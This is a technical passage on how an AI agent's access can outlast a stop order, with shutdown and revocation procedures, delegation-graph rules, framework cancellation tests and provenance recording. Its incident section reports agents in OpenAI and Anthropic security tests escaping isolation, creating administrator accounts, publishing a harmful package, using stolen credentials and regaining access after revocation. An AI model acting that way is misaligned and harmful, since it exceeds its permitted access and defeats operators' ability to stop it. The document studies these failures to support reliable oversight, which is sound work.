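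Queued jobs and cloud machines can continue in the same way. But if the conversion needs the agent's token to fetch each file from a second service, it will fail at the next file, possibly with half the results converted. Revocation alone therefore doesn't show whether accepted work has stopped. To make sure it stops, either the service has to check the grant again while the work runs, for example with a fence at the GPU, or the operator has to cancel the work separately.

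### Closing path 7

The operator should begin before deleting the agent's files, because they may contain the only copy of the token that the operator can find:

1. Save the token securely and identify its issuer, type, expiry time and the services that accept it.
2. Block the agent's refresh tokens, token exchanges and any other way to get new tokens.
3. Revoke the token. If the operator doesn't have the agent's OAuth credentials, the issuer's administrator has to do this.
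4. If the token is self-contained, ask the service to refuse its ID. If the service can't do that, wait until 16:41. Changing the issuer's signing key would also work once every service stopped accepting the old key, but it would invalidate everyone else's tokens too.
5. After any cache has expired, present the saved token to each service in a harmless request and confirm that it refuses it.
6. Search the issuer's log for exchanges and the services' logs for work that programs started with the token. Revoke the new tokens and cancel the work.
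7. Stop the script, and check whether it has any other credentials.

Step 5 is better evidence than the issuer's reply to the revocation request because it tests the services that control the hardware. If a service has several servers with separate caches, one refusal shows only that one server has stopped accepting the token, so the operator should wait until the longest cache time has passed.

After these steps, no copy of the token will work, though the operator still won't know who has copies. If the issuer doesn't log exchanges, the operator can't rule out that somebody derived another token from this one before step 2. Path 7 then stays open until the longest lifetime the issuer allows for derived tokens has passed.

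## What happens to access that was shared with other agents?

In path 8, the agent asked a peer agent, which also works for another team, to benchmark the new model. The operator who gave the stop order may have no administrative control over the peer.

What the operator can withdraw depends on what the agent gave the peer:

| What the agent gave | Example | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
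| A token | A cloud token in a message | Revoke the token |
| A task | "Benchmark this model", which the peer does with its own permissions | Ask the peer or its operator to stop, since there is no credential to revoke |
| Information | The location of a script that gets a new token for any account in the research group | Change what the information leads to, such as who may run the script |

A request that looks like a plain task may also leave a credential with the agent that receives it. In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard for communication between agents built by different organisations, a task request can include a web address for progress reports and a token to use there.

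### What cancelling a task means

The Model Context Protocol has an extension for long tool calls called *Tasks*. The server replies with a task ID and works in the background, while the client checks the status from time to time. The extension requires the server to acknowledge a valid cancellation request, but not to stop the work. After the acknowledgement, the status may still be "working", and the task may finish normally.

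The client may delete its record of the task as soon as it has sent the cancellation. This is risky for a stop order because the extension has no command for listing tasks, so a harness that deletes the task ID may leave the operator with no way to ask about the task. The November 2025 version did have a list command, but a server that did not restrict it properly could expose other callers' tasks. Servers may also use the ID as a bearer token for the stored task, so the operator should keep it as securely as a password.

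A server can mark a task as failed once its time limit has passed, and later delete the record. Neither a "failed" status nor a "not found" error proves that the work has ended.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* states that the server will attempt to cancel a task but that "success is not guaranteed", for example because the task has reached a stage where the server can't cancel it. A client can list only the tasks visible to its own identity, so the operator may have to request the list under the agent's identity. The list may also omit work that the server has passed on to others, because the protocol lets agents cooperate without revealing their internal state or tools.

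Even a "canceled" status can be wrong. a2akit, a library for building A2A servers, gives a worker 60 seconds by default to respond to a cancellation. If the worker doesn't respond, the library changes the stored status to "canceled". The documented sequence has no step that kills the worker, so a benchmark that never checks for cancellation could keep running.

### Which agents should lose access?

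Before asking anyone to stop, the operator has to work out which agents depended on the withdrawn grant. A delegation graph has a node for each team or agent and an arrow for each delegation. Its roots are the nodes whose authority comes from no other node, such as the two teams here.

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) treat each arrow as a contract with conditions, such as expiry after ten seconds. The authorization system checks these conditions when an agent acts. Ibrahim and Li argue that OAuth tokens are poorly suited to long chains because a token's contents are fixed once it is issued and each further agent needs another nested token.

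Suppose the agent also has an assistant that nobody else uses, and the peer has a worker of its own:

```
Team 1 → agent → assistant
         agent → peer → worker
Team 2 → peer
```

The stop order withdraws the arrow from Team 1 to the agent. Deleting every descendant of that arrow would remove all four agents and interrupt Team 2's work. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a more precise rule. Let *G* be the graph, *R* the set of withdrawn arrows, and reach(*G*) the set of nodes that can be reached from at least one root. The agents that lose their authority are:

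reach(*G*) ∖ reach(*G* ∖ *R*)

The symbol ∖ means "without". In this example:

1. Before the withdrawal, the agent, assistant, peer and worker are all reachable.
2. Without the arrow from Team 1 to the agent, only the peer and worker are reachable, through Team 2.
3. The difference is the agent and the assistant, so only they lose their authority.

The two methods give different answers for several withdrawals in this graph:

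| Withdrawn arrows | VERA's rule removes | Deleting every descendant removes |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 → agent | Agent, assistant | Agent, assistant, peer, worker |
| Agent → peer | Nobody | Peer, worker |
| Team 2 → peer | Nobody | Peer, worker |
| Agent → peer and Team 2 → peer | Peer, worker | Peer, worker |

In the last row, a program that calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately on the original graph and then combines the answers removes nobody, even though the peer has lost both its sources of authority. In tests on random graphs, Liu and colleagues found that this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawals. The program can avoid the error by removing all the withdrawn arrows before it calculates.

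A method can also remove too little access. If the peer belonged to another company and had no support from Team 2, it should lose its authority when the agent does. A program that follows delegations only within Team 1's company would miss anything the peer had passed on.

### How well VERA works

Liu and colleagues tested the rule by running 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. They then selected 320 withdrawals that left a shared agent with another source of authority. In all 320, VERA's rule kept the agent, while deleting every descendant removed it.

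That perfect score was guaranteed, because the rule itself defined the correct answer. The simpler methods' results are more informative: over 1,960 withdrawals, deleting every descendant gave the correct set in 35.7% of cases, and staying within one organisation did so in 49.0%. But the researchers chose the workflows, so these rates don't show how often agents share a peer in practice. Liu and colleagues also extracted 47 graphs from 28 LangGraph applications written by other people, and 31 of the graphs had a node with several parents. Those graphs show how the code passes control between steps, which may differ from who authorised whom.

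The calculation takes about 2 milliseconds for 2,000 agents, and checking the digital signatures on the evidence takes about half a second. The signatures let another organisation check the result without contacting a central service. Whoever deploys an agent signs a complete list of the delegations it has accepted, so nobody can make a working agent look cut off by omitting a delegation.

VERA's answer covers only the delegations and withdrawals that reach the checker. If an agent told a peer about the token script in an ordinary message, that would create no arrow. VERA also doesn't deliver withdrawals to the services that must enforce them.

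The rule applies only where one remaining source of authority is enough for the peer to keep working. If the peer may work only while both teams approve, the operator needs a different rule that stops the peer when Team 1's approval is withdrawn.

### Why the graph may need its history

In the example, VERA's rule keeps the worker because the peer still has Team 2's support. But the peer may have created the worker only to run Team 1's benchmark. The graph has the same arrow from peer to worker whichever team the worker serves, so Team 1's work could continue on Team 2's authority.

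A separate graph for each team and purpose would avoid this. VERA's records can support such graphs because each delegation has fields for the tenant (the customer or team it serves), the resource and the action. Somebody still has to enter the correct team when the peer delegates.

Choi and colleagues showed with their two cases of identical access that the right answer can depend on who granted what. In their system, each delegated grant names the earlier grant it relied on and lapses when that grant does. They prove that, under several restrictions, these records agree with a simple graph. One restriction rules out an issuer that still has the same access from another source after the grant it relied on has lapsed. If both teams' grants cover the same permission and purpose, the peer in path 8 is such an issuer, so the simple graph isn't enough.

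The operator also has to know what happens to arrows below the one they withdraw. Choi and colleagues compare two rules:

- Under the "persistent" rule, a revocation removes only the named arrow. Later arrows stay in the record and can work again if somebody restores the access above them.
- Under the "cascading" rule, the system also removes every arrow that starts at an agent without authority.

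If the team restarts the agent next week under a new approval, the persistent rule could revive this week's delegations.

The history stays small even for a large group of agents. Without revocation, one bit per agent is enough for each permission. With the persistent rule, the number of bits grows with the square of the number of agents, so 1,000 agents need about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. Limiting each agent to one source of authority would take fewer bits, but the peer could no longer have support from both teams.

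Language models are a poor substitute for such a record. Choi and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 16 pairs of cases that had the same current access but opposite correct answers. With only a short extract of past events, the models got both answers right in at most two pairs. With a trusted decision added for each case, they got 15 or 16 pairs right. Much of the failure probably came from missing information, because in a related test with GPT-5.6 the two extracts in each pair were identical. Some models also answered wrongly from saved records that contained enough information to answer correctly. An operator should therefore have ordinary software calculate the result from the grants, rather than ask an agent to judge from its notes.

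### Agents that are copied, replaced or rolled back

An agent may also share its access with later versions of itself. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, consider agents that can edit their own code and produce successors. In their example, an agent has permission to spend 100 units and run as one copy. It produces two successors, and each passes a check that it stays within the original limits. If both inherit the whole grant, together they can spend 200 units and run as two copies. A grant of 100 GPU-hours would double in the same way.

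| Event | What can go wrong | Zhu and Wang's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Each copy gets the full budget | Divide the unspent budget among the copies and retire the original |
| Replacement | A crash between starting the new version and retiring the old one leaves both active | Make both changes in a single transaction, so that either both happen or neither does |
| Rollback | The restored version uses an old grant that somebody has revoked or that it has already spent | Treat it as a new version, with a new ID and no refund of the budget |

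Each version's record lists the identifiers of all its ancestors. The service that controls the resource refuses a version's request if any of those identifiers has been revoked. The operator therefore doesn't have to find an offline copy, because its next request will fail.

Retiring a version of an agent, unlike revoking it, leaves its successors working, since otherwise no agent could ever be replaced. An operator who only retires the current version may leave successors running, so a stop order has to revoke the ancestor they all came from.

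Cutting off every descendant is correct in this system because each version has exactly one parent. After that, a version can continue only if somebody gives it a new, independent grant. A version can't combine authority from two parents, so the system couldn't represent a peer that two teams support.

The guarantees hold only if every protected request passes through the controlling service and every version is on record. Zhu and Wang ran 32 test cases through two versions of their software and got the expected decision in all 64 runs. The software also recovered correctly from 16 simulated crashes. However, it doesn't verify who is calling it. It also forbids two active versions from holding the same type of permission, so the tests don't cover two copies that share permission to use one GPU.

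### Closing path 8

Suppose the agent gave the peer its task through A2A. The operator can proceed as follows:

1. Save the task ID, the agent's messages to the peer and any settings for progress reports.
2. Ask the peer's operator to refuse new requests from the agent's identity. Otherwise a leftover program could submit the benchmark again.
3. Cancel the task and keep checking its status, without treating "canceled" as proof.
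4. Ask the peer's operator for every process, job, token and further task that served the benchmark, and have each one stopped where it runs.
5. Revoke any tokens in the saved messages, including the one for progress reports, and close any other route to access that the messages describe.
6. Leave Team 2's work running. If Team 2 wants the benchmark to continue, it has to approve it under its own grant.

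Step 4 depends on whether the peer recorded which team each piece of work was for. If it didn't, its operator may have to choose between stopping some of Team 2's jobs and leaving some of Team 1's running. If the peer's operator can neither list the work nor block it, path 8 stays unknown, even if the task's status is "canceled".

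## How often does delegated work survive a stop in practice?

The worked example shows that access can outlast an agent, but not how often it does. *Stop Means Stop*, by the independent researcher Sajjad Khan, provides controlled evidence on part of that question. Frameworks for building agents usually offer a way to cancel a run or limit its time. Khan tested six open-source frameworks to see whether a tool can still act after the framework has reported that the run is over.

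### Cancelled runs and missed deadlines

Khan wrote a very small program for each test, with no AI model and no randomness. An effect counts from its "commit point", the moment when a tool performs an outside action that it can't undo by itself, such as handing over an email for delivery. In the tests, the tool marked this moment by adding a line to a log. A violation occurs if that line appears after the caller learns that the run has been cancelled or has timed out. A tool that only keeps computing after that doesn't commit a violation.

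Whether delegated work survives a stop often depends on how the programmer wrote the tool. An asynchronous tool gives up control whenever it has to wait, and Python can cancel it at that point. A blocking tool keeps control until it finishes, so frameworks usually run it on a worker thread, a separate line of execution within the same process. Python has no safe way to end such a thread from outside.

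| Framework | Cancelled with a tool on a worker thread | Cancelled with an asynchronous tool | Deadline passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Late effect | No late effect | Late effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Late effect | No result | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Late effect | No late effect | Late effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Late effect | No late effect | No late effect with asynchronous tools; refuses to set a time limit on others |
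| CrewAI | Late effect | No result | The effect happened after the deadline, and only then did the caller learn of the timeout |
| LangGraph.js | Not applicable | Late effect | Late effect |

In every framework, there was at least one case where the effect happened after the caller was told that the run had been cancelled. The timeout results varied more. The tested versions of LangGraph for Python and Microsoft's framework have no time limit for a whole run, so Khan set the deadline in the surrounding program. CrewAI didn't break the rule as Khan defined it, but the caller had to wait past the deadline and the effect still happened. Khan also found that approval gates, which should hold an action until a person decides, let other actions through in every framework that has them.

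The late work in these tests ran in threads inside the framework's own process, so killing that process would have ended it. The tests therefore show that a framework's cancel command is weaker than killing the process. They provide little evidence about what remains after a kill, which all eight paths in the worked example survive.

A tool call that takes effect after it is cancelled can still create a new access path. If the call is a request to rent a cloud machine, the machine may appear just after the operator has received the cancellation notice and checked the account.

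Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a workflow engine that records each step so that a run can continue after a crash. Temporal passes a cancellation to a running tool only when the tool sends a progress message (a heartbeat). A blocking tool without heartbeats still completed its action after the caller had received the cancellation, while the same tool with heartbeats stopped in time. A tool that overran its deadline also completed its action late. Temporal documents this behaviour, so programmers can allow for it, but moving an agent to such an engine doesn't by itself make cancellation reliable.

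### Thirteen public reports

Each test creates the conditions for failure, so the results don't show how often failures happen in normal use. Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers to see whether users had had the same problems, and confirmed 13 direct incidents.

Only two of the 13 reports concern cancellation. In one, part of a LangGraph run didn't stop when it received the cancellation. In the other, a LlamaIndex step ran to completion after the run was cancelled or timed out. The other 11 concern approvals or work that a framework repeated when a run resumed. Khan's own timeout test on LlamaIndex found no late effect, so the LlamaIndex report also suggests that the small tests miss some failures.

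Khan treats the 13 reports as a minimum, not a rate. Nobody knows how many runs users cancelled in total, and a user who trusts the cancellation notice may never look for a late effect.

### A gate that every effect must pass

Khan's proposed repair is SoundGate, a separate program that has to release each effect before a tool performs it:

1. The tool sends the gate the ID of its run and a key that identifies the effect.
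2. If somebody has cancelled the run, the gate refuses.
3. The gate also refuses an effect that it has already released or that a person has rejected.
4. If the effect needs approval, the gate holds it until a person decides. Otherwise it tells the tool to go ahead.

After a cancellation, a leftover thread can keep computing, but the gate blocks its request to act. The gate blocked these late effects in all six frameworks. In 20 customer-service tasks, it allowed all 20 legitimate changes the agent attempted, typically delaying each by about one millisecond. Tools must not act when they can't reach the gate, so a gate failure stops the agent's work.

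The guarantee holds only if every effect passes through the gate. Connecting a tool to the gate takes 22 lines of Python, but a team also has to find every tool that needs connecting, and any tool it misses can act freely. Khan reduced this risk by having Linux block all network connections from the tools except those to the gate, so a missed tool fails with an error. Further rules blocked unapproved file writes, local sockets and shared memory. Khan's list of channels doesn't include device handles that a process already has open.

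In the worked example, the gate could block a new cluster job or cloud rental after the stop order. It would not close the eight existing paths, because it would have released the requests that opened them during the afternoon, and it can't undo an effect. Its coverage also depends on what counts as one effect. If the gate releases the command that starts the training run, the run can keep using the GPU without further approval.

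### Idle agents that keep their access

Evidence from companies covers agents that people stopped using but left switched on, rather than agents that were shut down. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* describes a 2026 report by Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days. These inactive agents still had their credentials and connections.

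Some of this access would be easy to use again. Anyone outside the company could start about a quarter of the idle agents by sending a request to the right web address, because nothing verified the sender. Of all the agents, 19% used keys or tokens that never expire.

These figures don't show whether access survives a stop order, because the agents may never have received one. Some were probably waiting for their next run. An agent that runs every 90 days, for example, counts as idle under the 60-day measure for the last third of each cycle. This problem is less likely to affect the 180-day figure.

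Arrakis also has a commercial interest in finding neglected agents, and its customers are not a random sample of companies. Some may have hired a security firm because they had lost track of their agents.

The survey is better evidence of what happens by default. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, says that nobody removes an unused agent's access because in most companies nobody owns the agent. That fits the cloud machines and scheduled jobs described earlier, which also remain until somebody removes them.

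### What OpenAI had to trace

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their agents had entered other organisations' systems during security tests. These were intrusions, unlike the ordinary delegations in the worked example. But investigators then had to find out which agents had taken part and what access was left, much as an operator with a stop order would.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated with each other in July, reached the internet and entered parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model drove most of the activity, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. According to Help Net Security, the evaluation organisation METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack.

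Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face pieced together more than 17,000 recorded events and blamed an autonomous agent system before it knew which model the system used.

The link came from comparing records. In its technical report, OpenAI says that on 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from an account on a third company's storage service. The agents had stored credentials and other material there. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, and its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

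Stopping the tests was only part of the clean-up. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, shut down six groups of containers and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages. They also began rebuilding the affected cluster and removing the files from the outside storage account.

On 19 July, agents running a different internal model in a separate test found material that the earlier activity had left in a shared service and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this while the material remained available.

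OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials in early July and rebuilt the service they had compromised, but by 8 July agents had found another way to reach the internet. An operator who checked only whether the old credentials still worked would have missed this new access.

OpenAI also needed more than one attempt to find everything that was running the research model. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the model's family was shut down, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model. It then found another, low-traffic version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July.

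Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The description of the later clean-up therefore comes from OpenAI, which had help from the security company CrowdStrike.

### What Anthropic had to trace

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six in which its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 entered one organisation in four separate runs. Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model accounted for one run each.

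The earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before the review. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the activity, and Anthropic was still trying to contact the third when it published its report. Anthropic might not have found these incidents without saved transcripts of the runs.

In the Mythos 5 run, the agent published a harmful software package that stayed online for about an hour. Fifteen systems downloaded and ran it, including one that belonged to a security company, whose credentials the agent obtained and used. The public registry's security systems removed the package, which prevented further downloads but didn't undo what it had already done on those 15 systems. The agent had also opened an email account and a registry account.

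Anthropic says it is working to repair the damage with the two organisations it reached. It doesn't say which credentials anyone replaced, so its report doesn't show whether the access had ended.

The incidents at both companies became public because they were serious, and the hobby network's cloud bill became known because it was so large. These cases are examples of what can remain after agents have finished, but they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary agents leave access behind.

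### Measuring device access directly

None of these sources measures how often an agent's programs can still reach a GPU or another device after the agent is stopped. Researchers could measure this by giving agents ordinary work and stopping each one at a random moment. A minute, an hour and a day later, they would check for open handles, shared GPU memory, queued jobs, cloud machines and working tokens.

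Researchers measuring how often delegated work survives a stop would need a record of every delegation made before the stop. Otherwise they would count only the surviving delegations they happened to find. Running each agent on a server, cluster and cloud account that nobody else used would make most of the record easier to collect, although copied tokens and tasks passed to outside agents could still be missing from it.

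The results would depend heavily on what the agents were doing. Agents that fix bugs inside one container might leave nothing running, while agents that train models might leave several paths to hardware open after each stop. The researchers would also have to find out which of the surviving jobs the team had wanted to keep.

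## What would a provenance record have to contain?

OpenAI and Anthropic had to reconstruct what their agents had done from saved files, transcripts and other companies' logs. An operator who records each delegation as it happens can search forwards from the original grant. These records form a provenance graph. Each node is a process, handle, token, job or similar item, and each arrow runs from a cause to what it created or gave access to.

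*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance records for AI agents, describes storing typed events, such as tool calls and messages between agents, and linking them in a graph. An ordinary log gives only the order of events. If two agents each submit a job in the same second, the order doesn't show which agent submitted which job.

### The events to record

| Event | What to record | What ends the access |
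|---|---|---|
| A process starts another | Both process IDs and start times, the machine, and which boot of that machine | The new process exits |
| A process opens a device | The process, the device and an ID for the open file description | The last descriptor, mapping or other reference disappears |
| A process passes a handle on | The sender, the receiver, and the file description or GPU memory block | The receiver releases it |
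| An issuer creates a token | The token's ID, the requester, the grant, the services that accept it and the expiry time | The token expires, or every service refuses it |
| A program derives one token from another | Both tokens' IDs and the requester | The same as for any token |
| A program submits a job | The scheduler, the job ID, the submitting process and its credential | The job has ended and can't requeue or repeat |
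| A program sends a service any other request | The service, a request ID, the requester and everything the service created | All the resulting work has ended |

The record needs more than a process ID to identify a process, because the kernel reuses process IDs. If a token has no ID, the operator can store a hash of it, which is a short fingerprint that can't be turned back into the token.

Surapani and colleagues propose that the record of a tool call should also contain the chain of people and programs behind the call, the operation, its target and arguments, and the scope of the delegated authority. The start of the chain, such as "Team 1's approval of agent-17", matters most for a stop order.

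The record needs the end events in the table's last column as much as it needs the other entries, because if an item has no end event, the operator has to assume that it is still active. A service's reply to a request doesn't count as an end event.

### The descent query

The operator wants to find everything still alive that descends from one root of authority. This is an ordinary graph search:

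1. Put the root on a list.
2. Take the next unchecked item and find every event in which it was the cause.
3. Add whatever those events created or passed on, unless it is already on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every item has been checked.
5. Report the items that have no end event.

If *D*(*r*) is the set of everything the search reaches from root *r*, and *E*<sub>*t*</sub> is the set of items that have ended by time *t*, then the items still active at time *t* are *D*(*r*) ∖ *E*<sub>*t*</sub>. The search has to continue through items that have ended. In path 1, the shell that started the training run may have exited hours ago, and a search that stopped at the shell would miss the run.

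Suppose the operator kills only the agent's own process at 16:00 and runs the query five minutes later. With a complete record, it would return:

| Path | Chain from the agent | Still alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shell (exited) → training run | The training run and its GPU descriptor |
| 2 | Open file description A → helper | The helper's descriptor |
| 3 | GPU memory block → inference server | The server's reference to the block |
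| 4 | `docker run` (exited) → request → container | The container |
| 5 | `sbatch` (exited) → job 4817 | The job, even if it is still in the queue |
| 6 | Launch request → cloud machine → role credentials | The machine and its current credentials |
| 7 | Token → script's copy | The token and the script |
| 8 | Task request → benchmark | The benchmark |

In path 8, the arrow has to lead to the task, not the whole peer agent, because otherwise the search would also return everything the peer does for Team 2. The operator still has to check separately for other sources of authority, as in VERA's rule.

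### What Linux audit records

Linux has a built-in audit system that logs system calls matching an administrator's rules. One rule can log every opening of GPU 3's device file, with the time, the process, its parent, its account and the program it was running.

Each entry also contains a login ID. The login software normally sets this number when a person logs in, and every child process inherits it. The ID stays the same if a process switches to another account or its parent exits, so searching for it can find an orphaned training run that no longer appears below the agent in the process tree.

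A harness that runs as a background service usually has no login ID, because nobody logged in to start it. The operator can have a launcher set a different login ID for each agent before starting the harness. The kernel then assigns an audit session number, and child processes inherit both. The audit session number is separate from the session ID that Slurm stores.

Inheritance doesn't help with the container in path 4. The container daemon started when the machine booted, so it has no login ID to pass on:

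| | Training run (path 1) | Container (path 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Login ID | 5017 | 4294967295 |
| Audit session | 42 | 4294967295 |
| Inherited from | The agent | The container daemon |

The number 4294967295 means "unset". A search for 5017 finds the `docker run` command but not the container, and a search for the unset value finds every container on the server. A service that the agent starts with `systemd-run` has the same problem.

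A process with an unset login ID can usually choose one without special rights, so an ID that first appears inside a container is weak evidence. Once the ID is set, changing it requires administrator rights, and an administrator can lock it so that it can't be changed at all.

Audit entries for path 2 are also incomplete. A rule can log the system call that sends a message over a local socket, but the entry records the message's address in memory and omits the descriptors attached to the message.

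### Recording the whole system

Whole-system provenance is meant to record every exchange between processes, files, sockets and other kernel objects. Bates, Tian and colleagues built Linux Provenance Modules (LPM) to do this, as described in *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel*. Linux already has points, called hooks, where security software can refuse an operation. LPM adds more than 170 hooks, each directly after one of the existing ones, so it records only operations that the kernel has permitted. LPM refuses any operation it can't record.

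LPM's `FindSuccessors` function lists everything derived from a given object. Bates and colleagues designed it to find where sensitive data had spread, but it is essentially the descent query applied to data. They report an overhead as low as 2.7%.

Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture*, present a later system, CamFlow, which mostly uses the kernel's existing hooks and is therefore easier to keep up to date. It creates a new version of an object's node whenever information flows into it, so the graph shows what a process had received before each action. Its overhead depends heavily on the program:

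| Workload | Without recording | With full recording | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the Linux kernel | 433 seconds | 442 seconds | 2% |
| Simulated mail server | 71 seconds | 79 seconds | 11% |
| Apache web server | 8,235 requests per second | 7,269 requests per second | 12% |
| One type of request to the Redis database | 1.44 million per second | 1.12 million per second | 22% |

Programs that make many short system calls are affected most. A training run that spends nearly all its time computing on a GPU would probably be closer to the first row, although Pasquier and colleagues didn't test one.

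Fetching one web page from the command line produced 12.45 kilobytes of records. A million similar commands would produce about 12.5 gigabytes. A compression method that other researchers used on CamFlow's data would reduce that to roughly one gigabyte. Leaving out directories and permission checks reduced the volume by 20%.

CamFlow can also limit its record to what flows outward from a chosen process. This suits a stop order, provided the operator turns it on before the agent's first action. Pasquier and colleagues warn that a selective record is no longer guaranteed to be complete. Their example settings leave out character devices, which normally include GPU device files, so an operator who copied them would have no record of processes opening the GPU.

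Neither system can follow work that a process sends to a GPU through a memory mapping, because sending it requires no system call, but both can record that the process created the mapping.

### When everything appears connected

CamFlow records traffic over local sockets, so it can connect the agent's `docker run` command to the container daemon, and the daemon to the container. But it also connects the container to every other request the daemon has received since starting, because the kernel's hooks don't show which request led to which container.

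This problem is called dependence explosion. *ProTracer* (2016) explains that a cautious system has to assume that each input to a process may have influenced every later output. Suppose the daemon receives 100 requests and starts a container after each one. The first container is linked to one request, the second to two, and so on, for a total of 5,050 links, of which only 100 are correct. If the agent sent the first request, the descent query returns all 100 containers.

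*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu) describes a case in which a user clicked a link in an email and the browser downloaded a harmful program. The Linux audit log linked that program to a browser with 225 network connections, only one of which had supplied the file.

### Dividing a program's work into units

Lee and colleagues' system, BEEP, reduces these false links by dividing a long-running process into units, each of which normally handles one request, email or web page:

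1. BEEP runs the program on typical tasks to find its main loops. Each round of such a loop is a unit.
2. It finds the instructions through which one unit passes work to another, for example by putting a request in a queue in memory.
3. It modifies the program to log the start of each unit and the use of those instructions.
4. During a search, it follows links within a unit, and from one unit to another only where the log shows that work passed between them.

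All 94 long-running programs that Lee and colleagues examined had loops of this kind. The searches became much smaller:

| Search | Linux audit alone | With BEEP |
|---|---|---|
| Back from the harmful program | 51 processes, 15 files | 10 processes, 2 files |
| Back from 100 randomly chosen files, on average | 95 processes, 188 files | 7 processes, 18 files |
| Forward from an attack on a file server | 348 processes, 512 files | 4 processes, 1 file |

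The last row is closest to a stop order because its search runs forward from a cause. The attacker had changed the command shell's history file. New shells read that file when they started, so the audit log linked everything the user later did in them to the attack.

BEEP slowed the tested programs by less than 1.4% and made the logs about 12% larger on average. In a 24-hour test on one laptop, the combined log reached about 700 megabytes.

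The main weakness is the training in steps 1 and 2. If the training tasks never cover a certain way of passing work between units, BEEP may miss that link later. For a stop order, a missing link is worse than a false one because it could leave a container running, whereas a false link wastes the operator's time. According to *ProPatrol* (2018), ProTracer also uses training and modified code, while another system, MPI, relies on people to mark the tasks in a program's source code.

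A better solution is for the container daemon to record the link itself. LPM accepts such records from programs whose code it has verified. Bates and colleagues changed an image converter to report which input file produced each output, because otherwise every output appeared to depend on every input. CamFlow can add a program's ordinary log entries to the graph. A container daemon could record the caller's process ID and start time next to the new container's ID. If the caller connects through a local socket, the kernel can supply its process ID, which is how LPM's recorder identifies the programs that report to it. One such entry would connect path 4 to the agent without guessing.

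### Connecting records from several machines

A graph for path 5 needs records from the agent's server, the scheduler and the node that runs the job. CamFlow can use details such as addresses and sequence numbers to match a packet leaving one machine with the same packet arriving at another. Routers that rewrite addresses make this harder. LPM instead adds a digital signature to each packet, so the receiving machine can verify which machine sent it.

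Packet matching can connect the agent's server to the scheduler, but the scheduler handles everyone's jobs, so the explosion simply happens there. A request ID avoids this if every program along the way stores it:

```
request r-512   cause: agent-17        root: Team 1's approval
job 4817        cause: request r-512   scheduler: cluster A
process 90211   cause: job 4817        node: gpu-08
opening C       cause: process 90211   device: GPU 2
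```

The harness would write the first line, the scheduler the second, the daemon on the node the third and the kernel's audit system the fourth. If the scheduler discards the request ID, the second line doesn't show what caused it, and the search ends at the request. Zhu and Wang use a similar ID to match messages between services.

A plain request ID is easy to forge because any program can copy another agent's ID into its own request. Signed delegation records prevent this. Zhou and Zhang describe AIP, which uses signed credentials to tie delegated authority to particular tool calls. Cloud activity logs, Kubernetes audit logs and the actor chains in some tokens can show further delegations if they contain an ID that also appears elsewhere in the record. A signature shows who made a statement, but it can't show that the record includes every delegation.

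### Systems built for AI agents

Even a complete kernel record doesn't show which of the model's replies led to an action. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, connect the two from outside the harness. They use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. AgentSight copies the messages between the agent and the model from the encryption library, where they are readable, and also records processes, opened files and network connections. It links an action to a reply using three clues:

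- The action comes from the agent's process or one of its descendants.
- It happens within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Its arguments, such as a file name or web address, also appear in the reply.

A second language model then reviews the linked events. In one test, a web page with hidden instructions led an agent to send a password file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37 that covered everything from opening the page to sending the file. In three coding tasks, each repeated three times, AgentSight slowed the agent by 0.4% to 4.9%.

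The time window suits commands that run immediately, but a cluster job may not start until the next morning. AgentSight also discards kernel events from processes outside the agent's process tree, so it would record the `docker run` command in path 4 but nothing that happened inside the container.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, follow an agent's work through files. Their system puts a mark on the agent's process and spreads it by four rules:

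- A new process inherits its parent's mark.
- A marked process marks any regular file it writes to.
- A process that reads a marked file gets the mark.
- When a marked process exits, its parent gets the mark.

This catches some delayed work that AgentSight would miss. If the agent writes a script and cron runs it at midnight, the shell that reads the script gets the mark, even though cron started that shell.

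In the main test, an agent's script wrote a file, a second program renamed it, and an unrelated program on the server later read it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the chain in all 30 runs for each of its two versions on two types of processor. Langfuse, which logs an agent's model and tool calls, did not record the later read. Cui and colleagues designed the task to produce this chain, so the perfect score doesn't show how much ordinary delegation Agent-Warden would catch. The measured slowdown was 0.2% to 3.5%.

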